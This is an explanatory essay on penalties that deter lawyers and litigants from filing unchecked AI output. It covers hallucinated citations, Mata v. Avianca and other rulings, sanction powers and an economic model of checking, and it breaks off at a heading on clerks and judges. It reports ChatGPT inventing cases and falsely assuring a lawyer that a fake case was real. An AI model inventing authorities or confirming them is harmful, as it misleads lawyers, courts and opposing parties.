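# Designing penalties that deter careless delegation to AI systems

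## What careless delegation is and who can punish it

Careless delegation means passing on an AI system's output as one's own work without the checking that the task requires. It came to public attention after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Such systems generate text by predicting plausible next words, and they can produce hallucinated citations, which refer to a court case, quotation or source that does not exist, or do not match what a real source contains. Lawyers and people without lawyers have filed hallucinated citations in courts around the world. Judges have responded with fines, fee awards (orders to pay the other side's legal costs), referrals to professional regulators and sometimes the loss of the case. Careless delegation happens in every kind of office work, but most of the evidence comes from litigation, because opponents have a motive to look for errors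 and judges publish their reasons.

The offence is failing to check AI's work, not using AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ruling that made the problem famous, Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, provided that lawyers ensure the accuracy of what they file. New York's state courts have since adopted much the same position in a rule called Part 161, in force since June 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) explains that the rule permits the use of AI in preparing court papers and does not require lawyers to disclose it. A model rule that individual judges may adopt requires lawyers to review each paper carefully and make sure that it contains no fictitious material.

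The duty to check does not depend on the use of AI either. In State v. Smith (Nebraska Supreme Court, 4 December 2026), a lawyer admitted that her brief cited two non-existent cases but denied that generative AI had written the passage. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court struck the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, without deciding where the fake citations had come from.

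Deliberate fabrication differs from careless delegation in what the person knows. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, find this distinction in the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. A lawyer who unknowingly files an invented case fails in competence and diligence. A lawyer who learns or has strong reason to suspect that the case is false, and continues to rely on it, fails in candour, which is much more serious. Carelessness can therefore become dishonesty weeks after the filing.

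An error that survives a proper check is not careless delegation. Castel noted that merely incorrect statements of law do not warrant sanctions, and he distinguished an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped punishment after signing a complaint that contained a false allegation. That lawyer had relied on the client's signed verification and the firm's files, and had no apparent reason to doubt either.

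Verification means comparing an AI system's output with a source independent of that system, and the right check depends on the error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, explains which checks catch which mistakes. A free lookup tool will show whether a case exists. Finding out whether the case supports the point requires reading it, and finding out whether another court has overturned it requires a citator, a service that tracks later rulings. It may take a lawyer who knows the client and the case to notice a needless concession in the argument. Someone who has only run every citation through a lookup tool has therefore done some verification, but perhaps not enough.

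### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such injuries. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts and was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the papers while Schwartz did the work.

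Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and which he took to be "like a super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", meaning that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. The reply cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated cases with courts, dates and quotations. In all these prompts, he sought support for a conclusion he had already chosen and never asked what the law was.

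LoDuca read the result for flow and grammar but opened none of the cited cases before filing it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the authorities. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz unread, and neither man withdrew anything. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca won extra time by claiming to be on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one away. He then swore to an affidavit drafted by Schwartz and attached excerpts of the invented opinions. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz later admitted that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and "couldn't find it".

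The lawyers acknowledged the fakes only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz attached screenshots in which he asked the chatbot "Is Varghese a real case" and was told that it was. In his affidavit, he strongly suggested that he had asked this before one of the filings and that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he said instead that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the changed story as evidence of bad faith. Whenever he asked, the question verified nothing, because the answer came from the system whose output was in doubt. Schwartz also knew of free websites where he could have entered the citation.

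Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable, and ordered them to send letters to Mata and to each judge named on a fake opinion. The governing rule limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the same lawyers from repeating the conduct (specific deterrence) and to deter others (general deterrence). Several facts favoured restraint. The lawyers had already received heavy publicity, their remorse seemed sincere, they had clean disciplinary records, and they had not filed the fakes for financial gain. The firm was arranging its own training, and Avianca had not asked for its legal fees.

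The case is a less clear precedent on carelessness than its fame suggests, because much of what Castel punished was evasion. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April, and he described poor and sloppy research as unreasonable but not bad faith. But he also held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the original paper without making any inquiry, and that finding is about delegation itself.

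### The harm a penalty has to weigh

Avianca's lawyers had to search for cases that nobody could find, and Castel lists the opponent's wasted time first among the harms. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, a 2025 decision of a civil tribunal in British Columbia, a woman without a lawyer cited four non-existent cases against a small company. The tribunal observed that a language model produces long submissions quickly, while the other side needs far longer to work out which cases are real. It ordered her to pay the company 500 Canadian dollars for its owner's time.

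Courts lose time too. During Castel's inquiry, the clerk of a federal appeals court in another circuit had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of its decisions. By the end of 2025, judges were complaining that fake citations distracted them from the merits of their cases (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

The client may lose a sound argument because the lawyer never looked for it, and may then also suffer from the punishment. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case described by the New York State Bar Association, a defence lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning. The federal court entered a default judgment against the client and ordered the lawyer to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

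The gravest harm is false law in a judgment. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals ruling, concerned a divorce that a husband had obtained by publishing notice of the suit instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, Nimat Shahid. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, and the judge refused in an order that relied on two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted that order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. When Shahid pointed out on appeal that the cases did not exist, Lynch did not address the point in her brief, and 11 of the brief's 15 case citations were fictitious or irrelevant to the claims they were meant to support. Lynch used one of the 11 to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees.

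An appeals court without a transcript of the hearing normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The two fake cases rebutted that presumption. The appeals court set the order aside and directed a new hearing, about twenty months after Shahid had filed her petition. It made no finding on who or what had put the fake cases into the order. The opposing party caught them, but only after the trial judge had signed it.

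Castel also listed damage to the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions, cynicism about the legal profession, and the risk that a future litigant will defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. It is harder to put a dollar value on these harms than on an opponent's hours, and a fee award doesn't repair them.

### Who can punish, and with what

In the United States several bodies can act on the same filing, each with its own test.

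| Power | Whom it reaches | What the decision-maker must find | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Lawyers, firms, self-represented litigants | Objectively unreasonable filing, not withdrawn within 21 days | Penalty paid to the court, non-monetary orders, opponent's legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | The same | Subjective bad faith, in the federal courts of New York's circuit | Penalty paid to the court, non-monetary orders |
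| Inherent power of the court | Lawyers and parties before it | Bad faith | Any sanction fitted to the abuse |
| 28 U.S.C. 1927 | Lawyers | Unreasonable and vexatious multiplication of proceedings | The extra costs and fees caused |
| Appellate rules (Georgia's, for example) | Parties and their lawyers | Frivolous appeal or motion | Up to $2,500 in Georgia |
| Bar discipline | Lawyers | Breach of a rule of professional conduct | Reprimand to disbarment |

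Rule 11 is the main tool for punishing careless delegation in federal trial courts. Whoever signs, files or later defends a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer a 21-day "safe harbour" to withdraw or correct the paper. A filer who does neither can be sanctioned for merely unreasonable conduct. When the judge raises the matter alone, the filer has no safe harbour, so the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bound Castel, requires subjective bad faith.

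The bad-faith requirement matters for careless delegation because a person who honestly believes that a chatbot cannot invent cases may not be acting in bad faith. Restrepo and colleagues note that the court in United States v. Cohen declined to impose sanctions for that reason. Castel found bad faith through the doctrine of conscious avoidance, under which a person who sees a high probability that something is false, and deliberately does not look, counts as knowing it. Other courts are stricter, so whether a lapse brings a fine can depend on the court. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, a survey of Rule 11 decisions, reports that numerous federal judges treat reliance on fictitious authorities as a clear violation even when it is unintentional.

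Castel named the court's inherent power as an alternative basis for his penalty. He declined to use section 1927 because the harms the lawyers had caused did not include delaying tactics.

Rule 11 does not govern appeals, so appellate courts apply their own rules against frivolous conduct. The Georgia court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rule allows, and did not need to establish that she had used AI. A New York appellate court went further in Matter of Julien v. Arthur (2026), holding that drafting an appeal brief with unverified generative AI is frivolous conduct if the brief contains false information. The holding also applies to people without lawyers. Of these tests, this one comes closest to making careless delegation itself an offence.

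Bar discipline enforces lawyers' duties of competence, diligence, candour and supervision, and it threatens their licences rather than their money. In Matter of Zareh, New York's appellate court publicly censured a lawyer after a federal court in Texas had reprimanded them over an unreviewed AI-generated brief. One ground was failure to supervise the associate who drafted it. Bar discipline cannot reach self-represented litigants because they have no law licence.

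English courts use costs orders, referrals to regulators and, at the extreme, contempt of court. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), the law report of an early stage of the leading case, concerns a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. The claimant's lawyers had cited fake cases in a claim against a London council. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) then dealt with that case and a second one together. The main question at the hearing was whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025), a statement by solicitors for the law centre involved. The judges did not start them, but they referred the lawyers to their regulators and gave guidance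 on the duty to check.

### What the count of cases records

Most figures on the subject come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in 2025. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out bare allegations by an opponent, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call, and he does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. In many entries, the filer never admitted using AI, and the judge or Charlotin inferred it from a pattern they recognised.

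*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The latest national breakdown is from 10 October, when Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, recorded 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. The US share is about two thirds, partly because American court records are so accessible. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, whom bar discipline cannot reach, and more than 800 involve lawyers. Trackers also differ in which cases they count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 for the United Kingdom by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

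Charlotin gathers his cases from referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about the cases that reach a written decision, but his database cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed, that a colleague removed before filing, or that a judge spotted but did not mention. Nobody knows how many filings contain unchecked AI output either, so the chance of being caught cannot be calculated from the number of people caught.

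## When checking pays: detection, penalty and the cost of care

A person deciding whether to check AI output faces a chance of being caught, but also a penalty of some size, a chance that nothing is wrong in the first place, and a check that takes time. The economics of law enforcement combines these in a simple model. Two American law-and-economics scholars, Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start from the rule that a person commits a harmful act if the gain from it exceeds the fine. In careless delegation the gain is the time saved by not checking. The fine is doubly uncertain, because the output may contain no error, and nobody may notice an error that it does contain. So a person who cares only about costs checks when

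*c* < *q* × *p* × *f*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *q* the chance that the output contains an error, *p* the detection probability and *f* the penalty. If half of all drafts contain an error, one error in five leads to a penalty and the penalty is $10,000, it makes sense to spend up to $1,000 on the check.

The penalty here must include everything the person stands to lose, such as a client or a reputation, and not only the sum a judge orders. Checking also carries the risk of more work, because in the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) a worker who finds an error must redo the task by hand. If *r* is the cost of redoing it, the condition becomes *c* < *q* × (*p* × *f* − *r*). An hour before a deadline, *r* can be very large, because nobody can rebuild an argument around real cases in that time. Lawyers have blamed lack of time in several of the court filings that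 Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected for *Who Checks the Citations?*.

Workers also choose how much to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* considers the case in which each further bit of checking takes at least as much effort as the last and catches fewer errors. A rational worker then stops when the effort of the next step outweighs the penalty it is likely to avert. A lawyer could easily end up confirming that each case exists, which takes minutes, but not reading the cases, which takes hours.

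### The penalty that matches the harm

For society, a check is worth making when it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, or *c* < *q* × *h*, where *h* is the harm a false output does once submitted. The person deciding whether to check faces the same inequality with *p* × *f* in place of *h*. The two conditions coincide when *f* = *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the detection probability.

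The penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability that the offender is penalized. Suppose that a false citation wastes $5,000 of other people's time and that one in four leads to a penalty. The penalty should then be $20,000, so that people who submit false citations pay an average of $5,000 for each one. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this formula to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who stated its essence in 1789. The economist Gary Becker revived the subject in 1968.

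When the expected penalty for an error is lower than the harm it causes, people check too little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a general problem among deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work. Each pays the whole cost of its checking but bears only a fraction of the harm from its errors. With a penalty of $3,000 and a one-in-four chance of incurring it, the expected penalty is $750, or 15% of the $5,000 harm.

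Punishing an offender costs money, and the offender causes that cost as well as the harm. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) shows that the best fine is *h*/*p* + *k*, where *h* is the harm, *p* is the chance of being caught and *k* is the cost of imposing the fine. In the paper's example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, has a 50% chance of being caught and costs the state $3,000 to fine, so the best fine is $10,000/0.5 + $3,000 = $23,000. The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as routine water testing, because one more offence does not raise them.

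An extension in the same paper fits court cases better. Often someone notices a problem, an investigation follows, and only some investigations end in a fine. Polinsky and Shavell divide each cost to society by the probability, when that cost is incurred, that the offender will end up paying. An opponent's hours spent searching for a fake case come early, when most offenders may still escape, so the formula multiplies the cost of those hours by a large factor. A judge's time at a sanctions hearing comes later, when a penalty is likely, so the formula counts it at close to its actual cost.

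### A brief with twenty citations

What the inequality implies for actual AI systems depends on how often they get citations wrong. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting prompts, reconstructed from court filings known to contain fake citations. They looked up the resulting 8,000-odd citations in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and in Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the case name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested, from late 2025.

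If a brief has 20 citations and each is false independently of the others, the chance of at least one false citation is 74% at GPT-5.1's rate (1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰) and 22% at GPT-4o's. If, for illustration, a full check costs $500 and catches every false citation, repairs cost nothing, and the penalty is $3,000, then checking the GPT-5.1 brief pays when the detection probability exceeds about 22% (0.74 × 0.22 × $3,000 ≈ $500). Checking the GPT-4o brief pays only when that probability exceeds 76%.

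Assuming that fake citations occur independently probably overstates the chance that a brief contains one. Fakes are likely to cluster in briefs on obscure points, which leaves more briefs with none and raises the detection probability needed for checking to pay. The cost of replacing the fakes also raises it, from 22% to 32% for the GPT-5.1 brief if that cost is $300.

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the smallest penalty that would make a lawyer check the GPT-5.1 brief is about $2,700, far below the $20,000 that *h*/*p* gives for a $5,000 harm. A court limited to what deterrence requires, as federal courts are under Rule 11, might therefore prefer the lower figure. But to calculate it, the judge would have to know what checking costs and how often the lawyer's AI system errs, neither of which the *h*/*p* rule requires. Both vary from one office to the next, so a penalty just large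 enough to make the average lawyer check would be too small to make a hurried one do so.

### Newer models

The comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o implies that a better AI system gives people less private reason to check, because it lowers *q*. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) reaches the same result in a numerical example with invented values, in which people check more when they use a cheaper model with a 20% hallucination rate than when they use one with a 13% rate.

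By late 2026 the best models had almost stopped inventing citations, at least in one body of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 models about Thai court cases and checked every statute section they cited against the Thai statute book. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2%. Several small open models, whose weights anyone can download, invented 24% to 53%.

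The table applies the same calculation to some of these rates. The last column shows the expected harm if nobody checks, assuming $5,000 of harm for each brief with a false citation.

| System and what it cited | False citations | Briefs with at least one in 20 | Detection probability above which a $500 check pays | Expected harm without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, US cases | about 25% | 99.7% | 17% | $4,980 |
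| GPT-5.1, US cases | 6.57% | 74% | 22% | $3,700 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), US cases | 1.23% | 22% | 76% | $1,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Thai statutes | 0.2% | 4% | Never pays | $200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Thai statutes | 0.02% | 0.4% | Never pays | $20 |

Once fewer than about 0.9% of citations are false, a $3,000 penalty cannot justify a $500 check even if every error leads to a penalty. The last column shows whether skipping the check is a problem for society. For the Claude models, the check costs more than the harm it prevents, so on these assumptions a person is right to skip it. For GPT-4o, the check is worth $1,100 to society, but a person with a one-in-four chance of being caught will still skip it. At that chance of detection, a rational person stops checking when the error rate drops below about 5.3% per citation, although the check remains worth its cost to society down to about 0.5%.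 When a better model's error rate falls between those two figures, people skip checks that are worth making. A penalty of *h*/*p* would close this gap.

American briefs still need checking despite the results in the table, because American lawyers mostly cite cases, of which there are millions, whereas Thailand has one statute book. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen (2026) asked 21 models to recover exact US case citations without a database, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Models could score badly by naming the wrong real case or declining to answer, as well as by inventing a citation, but the low scores do suggest that case citations are much harder for models to reproduce from memory than statutes. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate.

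The Princeton rates come from eight models, all defaults for free ChatGPT accounts, and the team's summary, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, limits the finding of no improvement to free and low-cost models. The finding is therefore most relevant to people without lawyers. The newer models also cited more cases per document, so 20 citations may be too few.

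Any such rate also depends on the database used to check the citations. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the same 400 AI answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of one citation database. The measured share of hallucinated citations was 15% to 21% with the sparse version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the fuller one.

### Errors that a lookup misses

Invented citations are the easiest errors to count. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked whether the full text of the sources that models cited supported their claims. On legal questions, with web search, 33.0% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5 and 35.6% of those from GPT-5.2-thinking failed this check. Across all subjects, real sources that did not support the claim were far more common than wrong references. On questions about research papers, web search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's wrong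 references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support in the source.

Those models are a year old and the questions were deliberately hard, but newer models show the same pattern. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, the best model met 90.58% of the weighted requirements across a set of US legal research tasks but got only 55.29% of the tasks entirely right. The same kind of error appears in the court record. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

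A misdescribed case is presumably less likely to be detected than an invented one, because someone has to read the case to notice the error. As models improve and stop inventing cases, the remaining errors are the ones least likely to be penalized, so a lawyer's private incentive to check falls faster than the social benefit of checking. A lawyer who has learned that the citations are always real may well stop opening them, and so stop catching the misdescribed ones.

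### Making the check cheaper

Lowering the cost of a check, the left-hand side of the inequality, also makes checking more worthwhile. For the GPT-4o brief, cutting that cost from $500 to $50 lowers the detection probability needed from 76% to under 8%, with no change in the penalty. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of checking limits AI use in regulated firms more than the frequency of error does. A firm choosing a tool should therefore ask whether the tool signals when it is likely to be wrong and whether its citations are traceable.

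Automated tools are reducing the cost of checking citations. Demir tested models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Each model was given a passage from a court opinion and had to pick the holding, or legal ruling, for which the court was citing a case. The best one matched the 88% accuracy of the strongest text-generating model at about 1/55 of the price, or a few cents per thousand questions. But these models still made the most important mistake, which is choosing a wrong holding when the right one is missing. When Demir removed the right holding and offered "none of these" as an option, the most cautious one picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, compared with 38% to 86% for the text-generating models. A tool like this can help a lawyer decide which citations to read first, but it does not replace reading them.

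Access to case law matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, so 20 lookups could cost $2,000. In Canada, a free public database covers every court, so skipping the check saves only minutes. One tribunal there remarked that a simple search is enough to verify a case.

### Becker's case for rare, enormous fines

Becker argued for rare detection and high fines, a conclusion that still unsettles people in the field, because detection is expensive and fines are cheap to impose. A 25% chance of paying $3,000 and a 1% chance of paying $75,000 both amount to an expected fine of $750. If people respond only to the expected fine, a court system could pursue one twenty-fifth as many offenders, raise the fine to match, and deter just as well for much less money. The same argument applies to any fine smaller than the offender's wealth,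 so the best fine would be everything the offender owns.

Polinsky and Shavell add that the probability of detection should then fall a little further, until the expected fine is below the harm. The last bit of enforcement deters people whose gain from the act nearly equals the harm, so society loses almost nothing when they go ahead, and it saves the cost of pursuing them.

Almost no legal system works this way, and the literature offers several reasons. One is that many people could not pay. Another is that most people dislike risk. A 1% chance of losing $75,000 frightens them more than a 25% chance of losing $3,000, which helps deterrence, but those who offend anyway bear a risk that counts as a social cost. Kaplow (1989) showed in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that this concern applies to acts that nobody should commit as well as to acts that are sometimes worthwhile.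 Deterring everyone usually costs too much, so some people will offend and bear the risk, and a smaller fine with more enforcement can be better. In one of his examples, the best fine is 9.84 units, although offenders could pay about 11.9.

Kaplow also pointed out that risk aversion explains little about low fines, because it is no reason to keep a fine low when raising it slightly would add only trivial risk. A fine of a few thousand dollars for a law firm looks like such a case.

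Bigger fines also lead people to try harder to hide assets and avoid detection, as Polinsky and Shavell note. If the fine costs more to impose as it grows, the best fine is smaller. If detection falls as the fine rises, the best fine could be larger or smaller, because catching fewer people also saves money.

### When the wrong person pays

Courts make mistakes, and mistakes weaken a penalty from both ends. Let *p* now be the chance that a filing comes under suspicion, *eA* the chance that a guilty person under suspicion escapes, and *eC* the chance that an innocent one is punished. Someone who skips the check gains *g*, the cost saved, and expects to pay *p*(1 − *eA*)*f*. Someone who does check still expects to pay *p* × *eC* × *f*, through wrongful findings. Skipping is the better choice when

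*g* − *p*(1 − *eA*)*f* > −*p* × *eC* × *f*

which rearranges to

*g* > (1 − *eA* − *eC*)*pf*

The economist Ivan Png pointed out in 1986 that letting the guilty go and punishing the innocent both reduce deterrence. Punishing the innocent does so because it shrinks the reward for behaving well. If 20% of guilty suspects escape and courts punish 10% of innocent ones, an expected fine of $750 deters only as well as one of $525 would if courts made no errors. This assumes that careful and careless people come under suspicion equally often. Careful people presumably come under suspicion less often, which would reduce the loss of deterrence.

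Wrongful findings could arise when a checking tool flags genuine citations as fake. The sparse database in Ovcharov's experiment flagged 54 citations as nonexistent, and all 54 were real. Liu and colleagues had AI systems check 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup did not contain. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and the more capable GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A court that relied on such a tool alone would punish innocent people. Asking the filer to produce the case, as Castel did in *Mata*, removes most of this danger for invented citations, though it adds a round of paperwork.

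Wrongful findings are an especially serious problem for Becker's proposal to replace frequent small fines with rare huge ones. In theory, the change leaves a careful person's expected loss the same, but each wrongful finding now ruins someone who did nothing wrong.

### People who do not know the odds

Deterrence depends on the penalty a person expects, and few people can know the true odds of being penalized when researchers do not. Someone who has never heard of a sanction may treat a 1% chance of one as zero, however large the penalty. Frequent, modest penalties at least give people some evidence about the odds.

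A person can also be wrong about *q*. Steven Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine. Someone who believes that a chatbot cannot invent cases puts *q* at zero, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality zero, so no fine makes checking seem worthwhile. Liu and colleagues cite courts that found that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can fabricate cases. A penalty can change such a person's behavior only by making the danger known, and a plain warning on a court form might do that more cheaply. For lawyers, not knowing the danger becomes a weaker excuse each year.

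### Punishing error or punishing fault

A strict penalty applies whenever harm occurs, while a fault-based penalty applies only if the person also fell short of a standard of care. Polinsky and Shavell show that if detection is certain and the fine equals the harm, people behave equally well under both. But the court only has to measure the harm to apply a strict penalty, whereas for a fault-based one it must also work out what precautions were worth taking.

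A compensating advantage of fault-based penalties is that people who meet the standard of care pay nothing and carry no risk of a fine, which matters to people who dislike risk. In principle, a fine larger than the harm also does no damage, since anyone can avoid it by being careful.

The choice between strict and fault-based penalties matters less than it seems when a citation is invented. Looking up the case would have revealed the problem, so the false citation is itself close to proof that nobody checked, and the court doesn't need to investigate how the lawyer worked. The choice matters more when the case is real but the brief misdescribes it, because a careful lawyer can misread a difficult opinion or read it generously on a client's behalf. A strict penalty would punish that lawyer too. It therefore seems to me that penalties should be close to strict for citing cases that don't exist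 and fault-based for misinterpreting real ones.

### Penalising the missing check or its result

A rule can also penalize the failure to check, whether or not anything goes wrong. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company storing chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the company for the tank or wait for a spill. Either can work if the fine is right, but the fine for the tank can be much lower because it only has to match the expected harm. In the twenty-citation example, a lawyer who files an unchecked GPT-4o brief creates an expected harm of $1,100. If detection were certain, a $1,100 penalty for every unchecked brief would deter as well as a $5,000 penalty for every brief that turned out to be false. Smaller penalties suit people who have little money or dislike risk.

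A failure to check is hard to prove, because an unchecked brief with no errors looks exactly like a checked one. Penalising that failure therefore requires some record of checking, which careful people must also spend time producing. Courts mostly take a middle course and punish the filing of a false citation, whether or not it misled anyone.

Improvements in AI models are another reason to be cautious about penalizing people for not checking. The right amount of checking depends on *q*, so it should fall as AI systems make fewer errors. A duty to check written for GPT-3.5 could require checks that no longer prevent much harm. A penalty for false citations adjusts without being rewritten, because people with more reliable systems incur it less often.

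### How much AI people use

Penalties affect how much people use AI as well as how carefully they use it. Polinsky and Shavell explain the difference with driving. A driver who pays for every accident considers both how carefully and how much to drive. A driver who pays only when at fault drives carefully but too much, because he ignores the accidents that careful driving still causes. By the same logic, a fault-based penalty leads lawyers to check each AI-assisted brief properly but file too many of them.

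That concern is realistic, because even a brief with no errors can burden others. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases, and less famous ones. The other side has to look them all up. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, so the total work of verification could grow even if error rates fall. Strict penalties for false citations would not fix this, since much of the burden comes from real ones.

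Discouraging AI use can also do harm, because some of its benefits may go to people other than the one paying the penalty. For example, a court may hear a sound claim that nobody could otherwise have afforded to write up. As a rough rule, AI help is worth having when the work it saves outweighs either the work of checking or the expected harm of not checking, whichever is smaller. *The Checking Problem* applies the first half of this test to firms. Using AI to pull figures out of documents is worthwhile even if someone reviews everything, because reviewing is much quicker than doing the work. The tool saves little when judging an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one.

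### Too much deterrence

A penalty that is too high can lead people to check more than the risk warrants. Suppose a court sets the fine at $20,000 because it believes only 25% of false citations lead to a penalty, when in fact 80% do. The expected fine for a false brief is then $16,000, against a harm of $5,000. At the 0.2% error rate of Claude Opus 5.5, a lawyer will pay $500 for a check that prevents about $200 of harm, and clients are likely to bear that cost.

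Uncertainty about the standard has a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell cite 1986 work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, which found that under a fault rule people often take excessive precautions to reduce the chance that a court wrongly finds them at fault. A lawyer who does not know whether a judge will accept a database lookup may read every case twice. How much checking is excessive depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary review, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that ratio for legal research.

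The other response is to give up on AI altogether. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising sanctions without making citations easier to verify, people without lawyers may stop using AI, while law firms with database subscriptions continue. They don't measure whether anyone has stopped, but their prediction follows from the inequality, because these litigants face the highest cost of checking and often use the free models that err most. They suggest that for some of these litigants, hiring a lawyer could be cheaper and less risky than using AI.

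## How unchecked AI output is caught

After a lawyer files a brief in a contested case, the opposing lawyer usually reads it first, then a law clerk (a junior lawyer who works for a judge), then the judge. Any of them may notice a false citation. Checking takes each of them time, but only the opposing lawyer gains much by reporting a false citation.

### The opposing lawyer

Exposing an invented case weakens the other side's argument and credibility. According to the New York State Bar Association, the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Flycatcher*, the trademark case that ended in a default judgment, found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotes. The side that exposes fake citations may also recover money. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered them in a filing.

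But a lawyer who checks the other side's citations does so at the client's expense, and most checks presumably find nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, points out that even a bulk-checking tool costs the client money. A lawyer has to examine each error it reports, rule out a typo and write up the result. So lawyers have good reason to read the cases that could decide the dispute and skip those cited for uncontroversial points. Fake citations in routine passages are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, though they also tend to do less harm.

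Some lawyers do not check the cases their opponents cite. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota landlord-and-tenant dispute, the judge asked the plaintiff's lawyer why he had missed several non-existent cases in his opponent's brief. He replied that he had thought he had the winning argument and did not need to look, according to the Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board*, issued in November 2025. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, which had several parties, the city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on the issue that concerned the city.

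Other discoveries of unchecked AI output may never become public. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the filer a 21-day safe harbour to withdraw the paper, and if the filer does so, there may be no ruling to count.

### Clerks and judges

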